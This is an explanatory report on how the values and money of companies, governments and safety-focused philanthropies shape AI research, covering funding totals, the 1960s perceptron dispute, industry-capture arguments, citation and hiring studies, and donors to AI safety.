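# How the values of funders and researchers shape AI research

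## Who pays for AI research and how values can direct it

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the design, training, testing and study of computer systems that do tasks that once required human thought. It requires salaries, data and a great deal of hardware. Companies and their investors pay for most of it, and governments and philanthropies pay for the rest. None of them can fund everything, so they choose projects based partly on what the people in charge believe AI is for. A foundation officer who fears that advanced AI could escape human control will pick different projects from a minister who fears losing a technological race. People have long disagreed about how much such beliefs matter compared with pay, profit and access to hardware.

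Values, or an outlook, are beliefs about what AI is for and what matters most in building it, such as speed, safety, profit or fairness. Compute is the computing power used to train, run and study AI models. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things better or more cheaply. AI safety research aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including a loss of human control over it. AI ethics research deals with harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse, and has its own funders and conferences. These fields overlap. People can classify a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably as either safety work or product improvement, so any total for "safety spending" depends on who classifies the research.

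### The payers and their size

Global corporate investment in AI reached $581.7 billion in 2025, more than double the 2024 total, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Much of that did not go to research. The total includes mergers, minority stakes and share offerings as well as $344.7 billion of private financing, and buying a company does not fund new experiments. The category of private financing closest to research received $143.2 billion, but it also covers infrastructure, models and governance. Relatively few people decide where the money goes, because most of it passed through a small number of deals. Only 28 of 5,505 private funding events in 2025 exceeded $1 billion.

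A newer figure covers capital spending, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the October forecasts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and got $720–740 billion for 2026, including over $210 billion spent in the third quarter. This is not a research budget either, because the forecasts cover the companies' whole businesses and the data centres that train new models also serve paying customers.

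Governments spend far less on AI research directly. The US federal government spent about $3.9 billion on AI research and development in 2024 and an estimated $4.2 billion in 2025, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). OpenAI alone spent about $16.3 billion on compute in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count. The White House requested just over $2.8 billion for 2026, though agencies usually end up spending more in this area than it requests. The stated purpose of "U.S. global dominance in AI" is a poor guide to which agencies get the money, since about 30% of the 2025 estimate is for the National Institutes of Health and about 20% is for the military.

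AI funding in China is harder to measure. Private AI investment there was $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States, but Stanford HAI warns that the Chinese figure leaves out government guidance funds. These state-initiated investment funds, which pursue both financial returns and official priorities, put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The distinction between state and company money is therefore less clear in China than in the United States.

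Philanthropy is by far the smallest source of funding for AI research. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from an online grants platform, lists the main funders of AI safety, and its figures add up to about $0.57 billion given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. One foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), accounts for more than half of the amount expected in 2026. These totals are rough because some money is counted twice when funders give to one another, and because Coefficient's 2026 figure covers catastrophic risks in general. They also exclude philanthropic funding for other AI work. Schmidt Sciences, for example, funds safety research, but most of its AI portfolio goes to beneficial uses and to speeding up capabilities.

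| Payer | What the figure counts | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors, worldwide | All corporate investment in AI, including mergers | $581.7bn | – | Stanford HAI |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Capital spending for all purposes | – | $720–740bn (forecast) | Fitzgerald |
| US federal government | AI research and development | $4.2bn (estimate) | $2.8bn (request) | National Science and Technology Council |
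| Philanthropies | Grants for AI safety | $0.57bn | $1.85bn (expected) | Manifund |

Based on 2026 figures, philanthropies will give about one dollar to AI safety for every $400 that four companies spend on buildings and equipment. The comparison is unfair to the philanthropies because their grants pay mostly for people and ideas rather than buildings and equipment. But even if only one percent of the companies' capital spending served research, that would be over $7 billion, roughly four times the philanthropic total.

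A small funder can still be important. A grant matters more when little other money funds the same work, and some questions may have hardly any other funding. Ten million dollars would be a tiny part of a data centre budget, but it could pay for a noticeable share of all the work in a field of a few hundred people.

### Four channels from outlook to research

An outlook becomes research when somebody acts on it, and the usual places to act are grants, hiring, compute and publication.

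Grants are the most visible way for funders' values to direct research. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reports on a September 2025 memo in which two White House officials told federal agencies to put AI and quantum computing at the top of their research priorities for fiscal year 2027. The officials appealed to rivalry, writing that "American dominance is not guaranteed". Who chooses the proposals can matter as much as which topics have priority. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) describes a proposed rule under which political appointees, rather than peer reviewers, would choose which proposals get federal money. Thousands of scientists objected. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, defended the change by saying that fewer grants now aim at groundbreaking ideas, and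 promised that National Science Foundation awards would stay merit-based. The $5 billion that Kratsios pledged for AI in science will come from that foundation, NASA and other agencies while total federal science funding is due to fall, so the pledge looks much like a change of priorities within a shrinking budget.

Private funders can judge the person as well as the project by the funder's values. According to Manifund, in October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money mainly from the philanthropists Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, withdrew a grant recommendation because the recipient had made public statements that the fund called "contrary to the values of SFF".

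Hiring reaches more people than grants do. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) cites earlier research finding that about 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry, so company recruiters and managers set the first research tasks of most newly trained specialists. In Houssard's own study of roughly 9,000 papers with published code, teams that mixed academic and company authors chose questions and working practices closer to those of industry than purely academic teams did, and had more success with both their papers and their software. The company partners may have influenced the academics, or the academics who join such teams may have已 preferred industry's questions already. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and nearly all the evidence on this subject has the same ambiguity.

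Access to compute limits which questions researchers can study. Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the centre of AI research has moved from universities to private laboratories with privileged access to data, compute and engineers. University researchers without thousands of chips cannot run experiments on training at the largest scale, however important they think those experiments are. Inside a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind), managers divide the chips among teams, and a team with a small share has to choose questions that need less compute. Companies can also direct research by providing compute for a particular topic. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power that it valued at $250 million,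 over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

Decisions about what to publish affect what other people can do next. A company may keep a method secret to protect its profits or because its staff think the method is dangerous, and outsiders usually can't tell which. Either way, as Chesterman and Loy point out, universities find it harder to examine, reproduce or contest results when the models behind them are proprietary. Some funders push for openness instead. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, required everyone it funded under a recent call on AI for science and safety to release their work as open source.

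The profit motive can shape research through all four of these channels as easily as conviction can. A company that hires a hundred people to make its model cheaper to run may employ nobody with any particular view about the future of AI.

### Influence, selection and common causes

Suppose a survey finds that researchers funded by a safety foundation worry about catastrophe much more than their colleagues do. The money may have changed their minds, or the foundation may have chosen people who were already worried, which is called a selection effect. There may also be a common cause, where the funder and the researchers both respond to the same outside fact, such as a technique that suddenly works or a new market. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the grant.

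Funded researchers can hold different views from unfunded ones solely because of how the funder chose them. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers think safety is the most pressing problem in AI, and a foundation gives grants to 100 of the 1,000, 90 from that group and 10 from the rest. If nobody changes their mind, a survey a year later will find that 90% of the grantees put safety first, compared with 12% of the other researchers (110 out of 900).

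If the same foundation instead awarded its 100 grants by lottery, about 20 would go to people who already put safety first. If being a grantee then persuaded another 70, the later survey would again show 90% of grantees putting safety first. Someone who met only the grantees, and only afterwards, could not tell the two cases apart. A survey taken before the grants would distinguish them, because 90 of the grantees would already have put safety first in the first case and 20 in the second. Few funders have published a survey of this kind.

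Funding that goes only to people who already agree with the funder can still increase the amount of research done. In the first case, suppose that 50 of the 90 convinced grantees would have found other support for the same work, while 40 would have taken jobs building products. The foundation has then paid for 40 researchers' worth of extra safety work without changing anyone's mind. A funder may care only about whether its money changes what gets done, not whether it changes minds. Career grants seem to be made on this basis. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers up to $200,000 to people who want to switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and presumably most applicants need the salary more than they need persuading.

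### Neural networks and the money around 1970

The best-known early dispute over method in AI was also a dispute over funding. Symbolic AI researchers wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols, while neural network researchers trained networks of simple connected units, adjusting the strength of each connection until the system gave the right answers. The most famous of these networks was Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, which the US Navy's research office publicly backed in 1958. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book that proved limits on what the simplest of these networks could do. By the usual account, it turned funders away from neural networks and towards symbolic AI.

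Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed many of the people involved, and the dates they gave don't fit that story well. Marvin Denicoff of the naval research office recalled that Rosenblatt was failing to attract more money well before the book came out. The Navy could offer $40,000 or $50,000 at a time, while the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA, the Pentagon body that Technology's Stories calls the primary funder of AI research in its first two booms, had already sided with symbolic AI. In one of the period's clearest cases of money redirecting researchers, a neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up the approach when its funding ran out in 1966 and moved into robotics under the symbolic banner. Growth in federal science funding had also slowed by then, and in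 1970 the Mansfield Amendment required Pentagon research to show a direct military use.

Olazaran argues that Minsky and Papert's proofs, which dealt with single-layer networks, did not settle the dispute by themselves. In his account, their pessimism about networks with several layers was a judgement, and it prevailed largely because the symbolic camp had stronger allies, ARPA above all. Their book then helped to entrench a preference that funders already had, by making it seem that no serious alternative existed. This account is persuasive about the timing, but it may underrate the technical obstacles. Rosenblatt's side had not worked out how to train networks with several layers. Special hardware for such networks would also have needed an unaffordable area of silicon, according to one comment on the essay *The Perceptron Controversy*, whereas an ordinary computer reuses one small circuit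 for everything. The two camps also did not answer to patrons with opposite values, since military money paid for the early work of both Rosenblatt and Minsky, according to an article in Communications of the ACM.

Neural networks came back in the late 1980s and now underlie the largest AI models. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt through the Navy, doubted that ARPA's preference had set the field back twenty years, because the necessary machines did not yet exist. Denicoff told Olazaran it was "too easy an answer" to say that Rosenblatt only lacked money. He had heard many researchers say that one more year and one more million dollars would have brought success.

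## The view that commercial interest sets the research agenda

Companies have since replaced the military as the main funders of AI research, and many academics think that commercial interest now decides what the field studies. Critics of the technology industry, such as Meredith Whittaker, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, argue that companies have captured academic AI. University researchers depend on company money, hardware and jobs, so on this view they adopt the companies' questions and avoid awkward ones. Economists such as Daron Acemoglu argue that markets can send innovation in a poor direction even without such capture, because the work that pays a researcher or a company best may not benefit the public most.

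People who accept the first version tend to want universities to refuse company money. If the second version is right, refusing it would achieve little by itself, because the neglected work would still have no funder.

### The case that companies have captured the universities

Whittaker, who worked at Google before becoming a prominent critic of the industry, made the general argument in a 2021 essay, *The Steep Cost of Capture*. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) summarises the essay as arguing that the industry's incentives affect which questions researchers think are worth pursuing and which answers lead to grants, awards and tenure. Companies can have this influence without giving orders, since a doctoral student who notices that colleagues with company ties have more hardware and better job offers may conclude that research the industry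 favours is better for a career.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies with tobacco companies. In 1954 the tobacco companies ran full-page advertisements promising to cooperate with health scientists, and set up a body to fund independent research. By 1986 that body had provided more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the science was sound, but most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and the people in charge refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. A funder can skew a field's research in this way by paying for honest work on other topics, without falsifying anything.

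Abdalla and Abdalla then looked up the funding of research faculty in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They could establish the funding of 33 people who had published on AI ethics since 2015. Of these, 19 (58%) had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. When they also counted student fellowships, internships and past jobs, the number rose to 32 (97%).

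These percentages need some care, because Abdalla and Abdalla could not classify the direct funding of another 16 ethics faculty and counted one small award the same as years of support. More importantly, the same share of AI faculty in general, 58% (48 of 83), had company grants or awards, so companies do not seem to have singled out ethicists, at least at these four universities. The capture argument could still hold, because it requires only that the people best placed to criticise the industry are no more independent of it than their colleagues. The study establishes a conflict of interest, but it does not show an effect on research because it did not compare what funded and unfunded ethicists wrote.

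Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim to prove that companies intend to influence academics, because the tobacco companies' intentions came out only through litigation, and no lawsuit had opened the technology companies' files in the same way. Their causal claim relies on evidence from other fields, mainly medicine, that industry money biases research. The nearest thing to direct evidence in AI is a set of leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and, on certain topics, to consult its policy and public relations teams. Those rules applied to employees and would affect academics mainly through joint papers. Google has also made the critics' argument itself, when it questioned research by a group critical of the company because Oracle, another technology company, funded the group.

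Disclosing such ties is not enough for Abdalla and Abdalla, who want universities to end them or cut them severely.

### How markets could misdirect research

Economists have a version of this view that doesn't depend on a conflict of interest. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) reviews several models of it. In one that Acemoglu published in 2011, researchers choose between improving the dominant technology and maintaining a second-best alternative, and they have strong incentives to choose the dominant one even when society would be better off with both.

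Suppose that a better version of today's standard method is worth $10 million, all of which its inventor can collect next year. An early version of a rival method would be worth $50 million to society, but only in fifteen years, when the standard method runs into problems. By then, other people would have improved the rival method and taken most of the profit, leaving its inventor $2 million. Almost anyone with salaries to pay would choose the first project, even if they cared about the public good.

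Other models reach similar conclusions. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016) find that competitors crowd into the areas with the highest apparent returns and duplicate work, while problems in other areas stay unsolved. Bryan and Lemus (2017) consider research in which each discovery builds on the last, and find that companies race towards whatever pays soonest instead of pursuing research with larger long-term benefits.

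A method's early lead can then reinforce itself. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, took off in the 2010s partly because chips designed for video games happened to suit it. Its success attracted investment, which paid for more data and better hardware, and these made deep learning even more attractive than its rivals. This doesn't prove that deep learning was the best available method. Klinger and colleagues compare its rise with the history of nuclear power, where early military demand locked the industry into a reactor design less suitable for civilian use.

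The rewards can also favour some users over others. Gnewuch and Ruas point to the pharmaceutical industry, where companies have neglected diseases of the poor because the patients can't pay much. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have a related worry that companies are building "the wrong kind of AI", which replaces workers when it could have created new tasks for them. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) mentions this worry in its discussion of corporate research.

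Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian make the more contentious argument that large companies sometimes employ leading researchers mainly to keep them away from rivals, leaving scarce talent idle. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, is sceptical. It cites Ronald Coase's complaint that economists use monopoly to explain any business practice they don't understand. A company might also hire more researchers than it seems to need because it can't tell in advance which of them will succeed.

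Models like these show that misdirection is possible, but they don't measure how large it is in AI. They also imply that researchers' values can partly offset it. If the market underpays for unfashionable methods, people who pursue one out of stubborn conviction supply some of the missing variety, as did the researchers who stayed with neural networks when the field had little support after 1970.

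### Values in the most cited papers

Both versions predict that published research will reflect what companies want. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) looked for this in 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Half the papers were from 2008 and 2009, and half were from 2018 and 2019. The researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line and marked every sentence that presented some property as desirable in research. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences and listed 59 values.

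Performance appeared in 96 of the 100 papers, generalization (working well on new data or tasks) in 89, and efficiency in 84. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Only 15 explained how the work would meet a social need, and another 17 named a need without explaining the connection. One paper discussed possible harms, and another mentioned that there might be some.

The share of these papers with at least one author employed by a company rose from 24% in 2008/09 to 55% in 2018/19. The share with an author at one of the largest technology companies rose from 13% to 47%, and the share with either a company-employed author or company funding rose from 45% to 79%.

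Birhane and colleagues argue that the dominant values suit organisations that already have money and data. Their best example is efficiency, which in most of the papers meant being able to train larger models or use larger datasets. Only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency valued low resource requirements, which a university with little computing power might have preferred.

The study does not show that companies caused papers to favor these values, though. Birhane and colleagues left comparisons between groups of papers to later work, so their results don't show whether company papers and university papers valued different things, or whether the values changed as companies entered the field. Academics have their own reasons to value accuracy and novelty. A short conference paper that has to satisfy technical reviewers leaves little room for social questions, and a proof about an abstract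 algorithm may have no particular harm to discuss.

The coding also involved some judgement. Pairs of coders agreed 87% of the time about which values a paper contained, but they would often agree simply because a value was absent, and a measure that corrects for chance showed only moderate agreement. The counts are so lopsided that the broad findings probably still hold. However, they cover 2008 to 2019, before NeurIPS began to require statements about broader impact.

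### How many papers companies pay for

Gnewuch and Ruas instead measured company influence by looking at research funding. They sorted 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 into those with company funding, those with only public or non-profit funding, and those that named no funder. The funding information came from the Scopus database, which extracts it mainly from acknowledgements.

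The industry-funded share rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that it fell because companies changed where they publish. Some of the best-known model reports, such as those for GPT-4 and Llama, bypassed the conferences. Their data end in 2022, so they cover almost none of the commercial boom that followed ChatGPT's release that November.

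These percentages are far below those of Birhane and colleagues, and the two studies overlap in time.

| What the study counted | Which papers | Share of papers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one author employed by a company | Most cited at NeurIPS and ICML | 24% (2008/09), 55% (2018/19) | Birhane and colleagues |
| Company author or company funding | Most cited at NeurIPS and ICML | 45% (2008/09), 79% (2018/19) | Birhane and colleagues |
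| Company funding in the acknowledgements | All papers at ten conferences | 4% (2016), 11% (2020), 9% (2022) | Gnewuch and Ruas |

The choice of papers explains part of the gap. Birhane and colleagues cite an automated count by Ahmed and Wahed, who found company authors on 30% of all ICML papers and 35% of all NeurIPS papers in 2019, well below the 55% among the most cited. The share is smaller still in Poleg's *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors*, which tracks every article that OpenAlex classes as AI. Company authors appear on only a small minority of these articles, even in 2025. Gnewuch and Ruas also had to leave out NeurIPS because Scopus did not cover it.

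The rest of the gap comes from what each method can detect. Company researchers rarely thank their employer for their salary in a paper's acknowledgements. If five Google researchers write a paper and acknowledge nobody, a count of affiliations will include it, but Gnewuch and Ruas would class it as unfunded. Acknowledgements also tend to omit free computing time and access to data, and some researchers forget to mention their funders. A count of affiliations misses papers by a university professor whose whole laboratory runs on a company grant, and it counts a paper by nine academics and one Microsoft summer intern as a company paper. Acknowledged funding is therefore best read as a minimum, while affiliation shows how often company staff take part but is weak evidence of who chose the research question.

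### Whether company money buys attention

Industry-funded papers attract more citations. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of them had high citation rates, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded ones. But these percentages come from an odd calculation that exaggerates the difference.

These percentages are based on the h5-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* papers from a five-year period have at least *h* citations each. The index was 570 for industry-funded papers, which is 12% of the 4,801 papers in that group. For papers with public or non-profit funding it was 893, which is 4% of 25,190. So the 12% had at least 570 citations each, while the 4% had at least 893, a much higher threshold. The method generally penalises large groups. Adding an exact copy of every paper to a group would usually lower its percentage, even though the typical paper would be just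 as good.

The medians are a fairer comparison. The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded papers. That is still a large advantage, but citations vary more within each group. The correlation between funding type and citations was only 0.133, which means that funding type accounts for about 1.8% of the variation in citations (the square of the correlation). Gnewuch and Ruas give the share as 13.3% because they use the correlation without squaring it.

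They also propose a Citation Preference Ratio, which compares the citations a group of papers receives with the number it would receive if citations simply followed the supply of papers:

Citation Preference Ratio = citations received ÷ (all citations × the group's share of all papers)

If industry-funded papers made up 10% of the total and received 15% of the citations, their ratio would be 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no preference. The ratio for industry-funded papers had risen above 1 by 2021. Unfunded papers had a higher ratio than industry-funded ones until 2022. This is hard to reconcile with their low citation counts and is a reason not to rely too heavily on the new measure.

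Two further findings, insularity and a bias towards recent work, are less serious than they sound. Industry-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than the average across the three groups, but publicly funded and unfunded papers each favoured their own group by more than that. Industry-funded papers also cited only slightly newer work. Their average reference was 4.79 years old, compared with 5.03 years in unfunded papers, a difference of about three months.

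Even the higher median, the solid part of the result, has several possible explanations. Companies may fund people who were going to write influential papers anyway. Some company papers introduce tools that many researchers then use and cite, such as PyTorch, Meta's programming library for building neural networks. Others report experiments that only a very large computer could run. None of these explanations requires anyone to defer to the companies, though the last gives companies more say in which experiments happen.

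### Researchers who leave for companies

A company can influence the agenda more directly by hiring the people who would otherwise set it. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publication records to US Census employment data and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The share working outside universities rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. New graduates have shifted toward industry even faster. In *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026) cite figures showing that the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 41% in 2011 to about 70% recently.

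Pay is an obvious reason for researchers to move to industry. In 2015 dollars, the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 a year in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, while the top 1% in universities went from $301,000 to $392,000. Hardware and data probably matter as well. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind most large language models. After that year, moves by researchers under 40 to large, established companies rose, while moves to smaller or younger companies did not. Large companies offered both high salaries and the machines to use the new design, so the timing doesn't show which of the two attracted researchers.

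Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left universities for industry with researchers of the same age and field who moved between universities in the same year. This is better than comparing them with researchers who stayed put, because everyone in the comparison wanted a new job. Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than the comparison group would suggest, and obtaining 530% more patents. The increase in patents is less dramatic than it looks because few academics patent anything, and the chance of getting any patent in a given year rose by only six percentage points. Earnings rose by 63% relative to the comparison group.

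Some of the people who left may already have been losing interest in academic papers, though the two groups were on similar paths before the move. A fall this large is hard to explain by loss of interest alone. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep results private.

The industry's share of AI researchers in the Census data rose by 20 percentage points, but its share of their papers rose only from 27% to 32%. Much of what these researchers now do is never published, so studies of publications will understate how much of the field's effort companies direct.

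It also complicates the evidence on quality. Jurowetzki and colleagues found in 2021 that researchers who moved to industry were cited more at first, but that the gain faded the longer they stayed. Their later paper, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), reports that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after the move. Companies may be steering people towards safer projects, or they may be keeping the most original work secret and publishing only the rest. They also like to hire people at a high point in their careers. According to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, a model from a 2025 paper implied that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times likelier to move in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. Somebody hired after an exceptional run of papers will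 probably have a less exceptional run next, wherever they work.

Whatever the answer, universities lose researchers to companies. In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) say that scientific institutions should build collaborative teams around a mission instead of trying to match company salaries. One of their worries is that universities will lose the people who can scrutinise the industry independently. Joint posts, in which a professor works part-time for a company, keep some of those people teaching but may compromise their independence. The professors Fortune (2025) interviewed disagreed about whether such posts are becoming rarer. In the Census data, which end in 2021, second jobs were becoming more common among AI academics.

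### Has AI research narrowed?

If commercial interest sets the agenda, the range of topics should narrow towards what companies can use. Klinger and colleagues tested this on AI papers in a large public archive of preprints, using software that sorts papers by topic. They found that the diversity of topics had stopped growing. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range than academic ones and had more influence. Companies specialised in forms of deep learning that need a lot of data and computing power, and did relatively little work on other AI methods, ethics or health applications.

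Gnewuch and Ruas found a weaker pattern in the same direction. The ten most cited fields accounted for 77% of the references in industry-funded papers, 75% in papers with other funding and 72% in unfunded ones. These differences are small, and all three kinds of paper drew mostly on the same few parts of computer science.

Both versions of the commercial view predict roughly this pattern, in which a field stops diversifying while its companies concentrate on one method. The same pattern would also appear if the method were simply very good. Deep learning's breakthrough came in 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. Google bought their start-up and hired all three the following year. In this case the company money followed the promising result, and Akcigit and colleagues describe the wider surge of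 corporate investment in the same way. Academics had good reason to take up the method whether or not a company paid them.

Deep learning has improved enormously since Klinger and colleagues collected their data, which strengthens this reply. They worried that the field might be locking itself into an inferior technology, and listed weaknesses such as poor performance outside the training data. The improvement makes it harder to argue that the field chose the wrong method, but a neglected alternative might have done even better, since nobody has tested one at the same scale. The complaint about neglected subjects is also separate from the one about methods, because companies could apply too little deep learning to unprofitable problems even if it were the best technique available.

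Universities have not simply adopted companies' priorities either. Purely academic work still made up most of the papers Houssard studied, and it still differed clearly from work with company authors. Zhao and colleagues examined papers on language processing from 2000 to 2022 and found that academic and company research grew more alike, especially after major technical changes. But companies and universities drew on each other's ideas, whereas the influence would be more one-sided if companies had simply captured academic research. They also found that academia lost some of its lead as a source of ideas during those technical changes, so the exchange may be becoming less favourable to universities.

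Academics also get a lot from companies. They use PyTorch without paying for it, and they build on models and datasets that no university could have afforded to produce. Mixed teams were more successful in Houssard's study, which gives academics a reason to join one even if nobody pressures them. A rule that cut all company ties would take these benefits away, and it would hurt the industry's critics too. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that critical research on a company's systems is nearly impossible unless the company grants access, so academics who want to do it have to accept a conflict of interest. They think legislation could force companies to open their systems to independent researchers.

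## The view that preventing catastrophe should come first

Some philanthropists agree with the economists that markets neglect valuable research, and think the most dangerous gap is in research on preventing an AI catastrophe. They worry that billions might die if people lose control of advanced AI or someone uses it to build a biological weapon. They put reducing that risk ahead of making AI more useful or sharing its benefits more fairly. The best-known donors who give for this reason are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, his wife Cari Tuna, and Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn. Much of the reasoning comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most measurable or expected good.

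### Why an extra dollar might go further on safety

Supporters of this view start from the size of the possible loss. If a disaster could kill all eight billion people alive, lowering its probability by a hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000 lives on average. Some supporters also count the people who would otherwise have lived in later centuries, which makes the number vastly larger, but the argument doesn't depend on counting them.

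Companies have reasons to prevent disasters too, but weaker ones. Suppose a company worth $500 billion plans to release a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $500 million. A safety measure that cost $5 billion and removed the risk would be well worth the money for the world, but shareholders would expect to lose money on it. Competitors would also benefit from any safety discovery the company published, without having paid for it.

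The people who run Lightcone Commons, a grant platform launched in 2026, think that both markets and governments neglect many crucial problems.

This reasoning does not apply to all AI safety research. Customers dislike models that ignore instructions, so companies will pay to fix that. Companies have much less reason to pay for some of Tallinn's priorities, which, according to Manifund, include speed limits for AI, certification of data centres, and off-switches.

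Effective altruists compare causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good it would do to solve a given share of the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve, and neglectedness is how much a dollar adds to the effort already under way. Multiplied together, they give the good that an extra dollar does:

Good done ÷ extra dollars = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)

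"% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel and leave good done per extra dollar.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people, which is 400 million expected deaths. Suppose also that a 1% increase in the field's resources would solve 0.01% of the problem, saving 40,000 lives in expectation. If the field now has $500 million a year, that increase costs $5 million, or $125 for each life saved. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that the best malaria charities save a life for several thousand dollars.

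The tractability figure looks modest, since doubling the field's budget would remove only about 0.7% of the risk even if the figure held at every level of funding. Safety is still more cost-effective in the comparison because the stakes are huge and the field is small. If the field already had $50 billion a year, the same 1% increase would cost $500 million, or $12,500 per life saved.

### The donors, from 2000 to 2026

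Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace this kind of giving to a small circle of enthusiasts for advanced technology. Campos has received grants from this sector for his own AI safety project. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and the institute shifted its focus to the dangers of such AI in 2005. A few private donors supported it. Much more money came in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit.

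Open Philanthropy soon became the main funder of work on AI risk. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz started in 2011. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, built up its AI risk programme from 2016, and by 2023 Open Philanthropy had made $330 million in grants for the field. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

The new funding came from people with a different outlook. MIRI's staff thought that making advanced AI safe was extremely hard and that progress might accelerate suddenly. Karnofsky and researchers close to him expected slower progress and a more manageable problem, so they favoured experiments on existing systems and close work with AI companies. Campos and Schiff describe a similar split today among donors and researchers who prioritise preventing catastrophe. Some hope to use language models to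 automate safety research, while others want to pause the development of advanced AI until someone has found a way to make it safe, so the two groups would spend grants in nearly opposite ways.

Tallinn set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2019. It has organised about $216 million in gifts and grants, including $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025.

Another large donor, the FTX Future Fund, lasted less than a year. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched it through its foundation in February 2022, with plans to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. AI safety was one of its main funding areas. In November 2022 FTX collapsed, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of defrauding customers. The fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its promises. Some grantees lost money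 they had already budgeted for, and some that had received payments faced demands to return them.

The field has since grown far beyond what it lost. The November 2026 edition of Manifund's bulletin gives these figures:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Budget for all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
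| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target in hiring material, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100m | Plan, with over $60m raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Main 2026 grant round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Expected total of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Private communication |
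| Five smaller funders together | $17m | $53m | Various |

The 2026 total is more than three times the 2025 total, but the true increase is probably smaller. Coefficient's 2026 budget covers all catastrophic risks, while its 2025 figure covers only two of its funds, one for AI and one for opportunities across global catastrophic risks. By late 2026, the public lists for those two funds showed about $287 million in grants for the year. The lists omit some large awards, including one of $160 million, so outsiders can't yet tell how much of the billion-dollar budget will go to AI safety.

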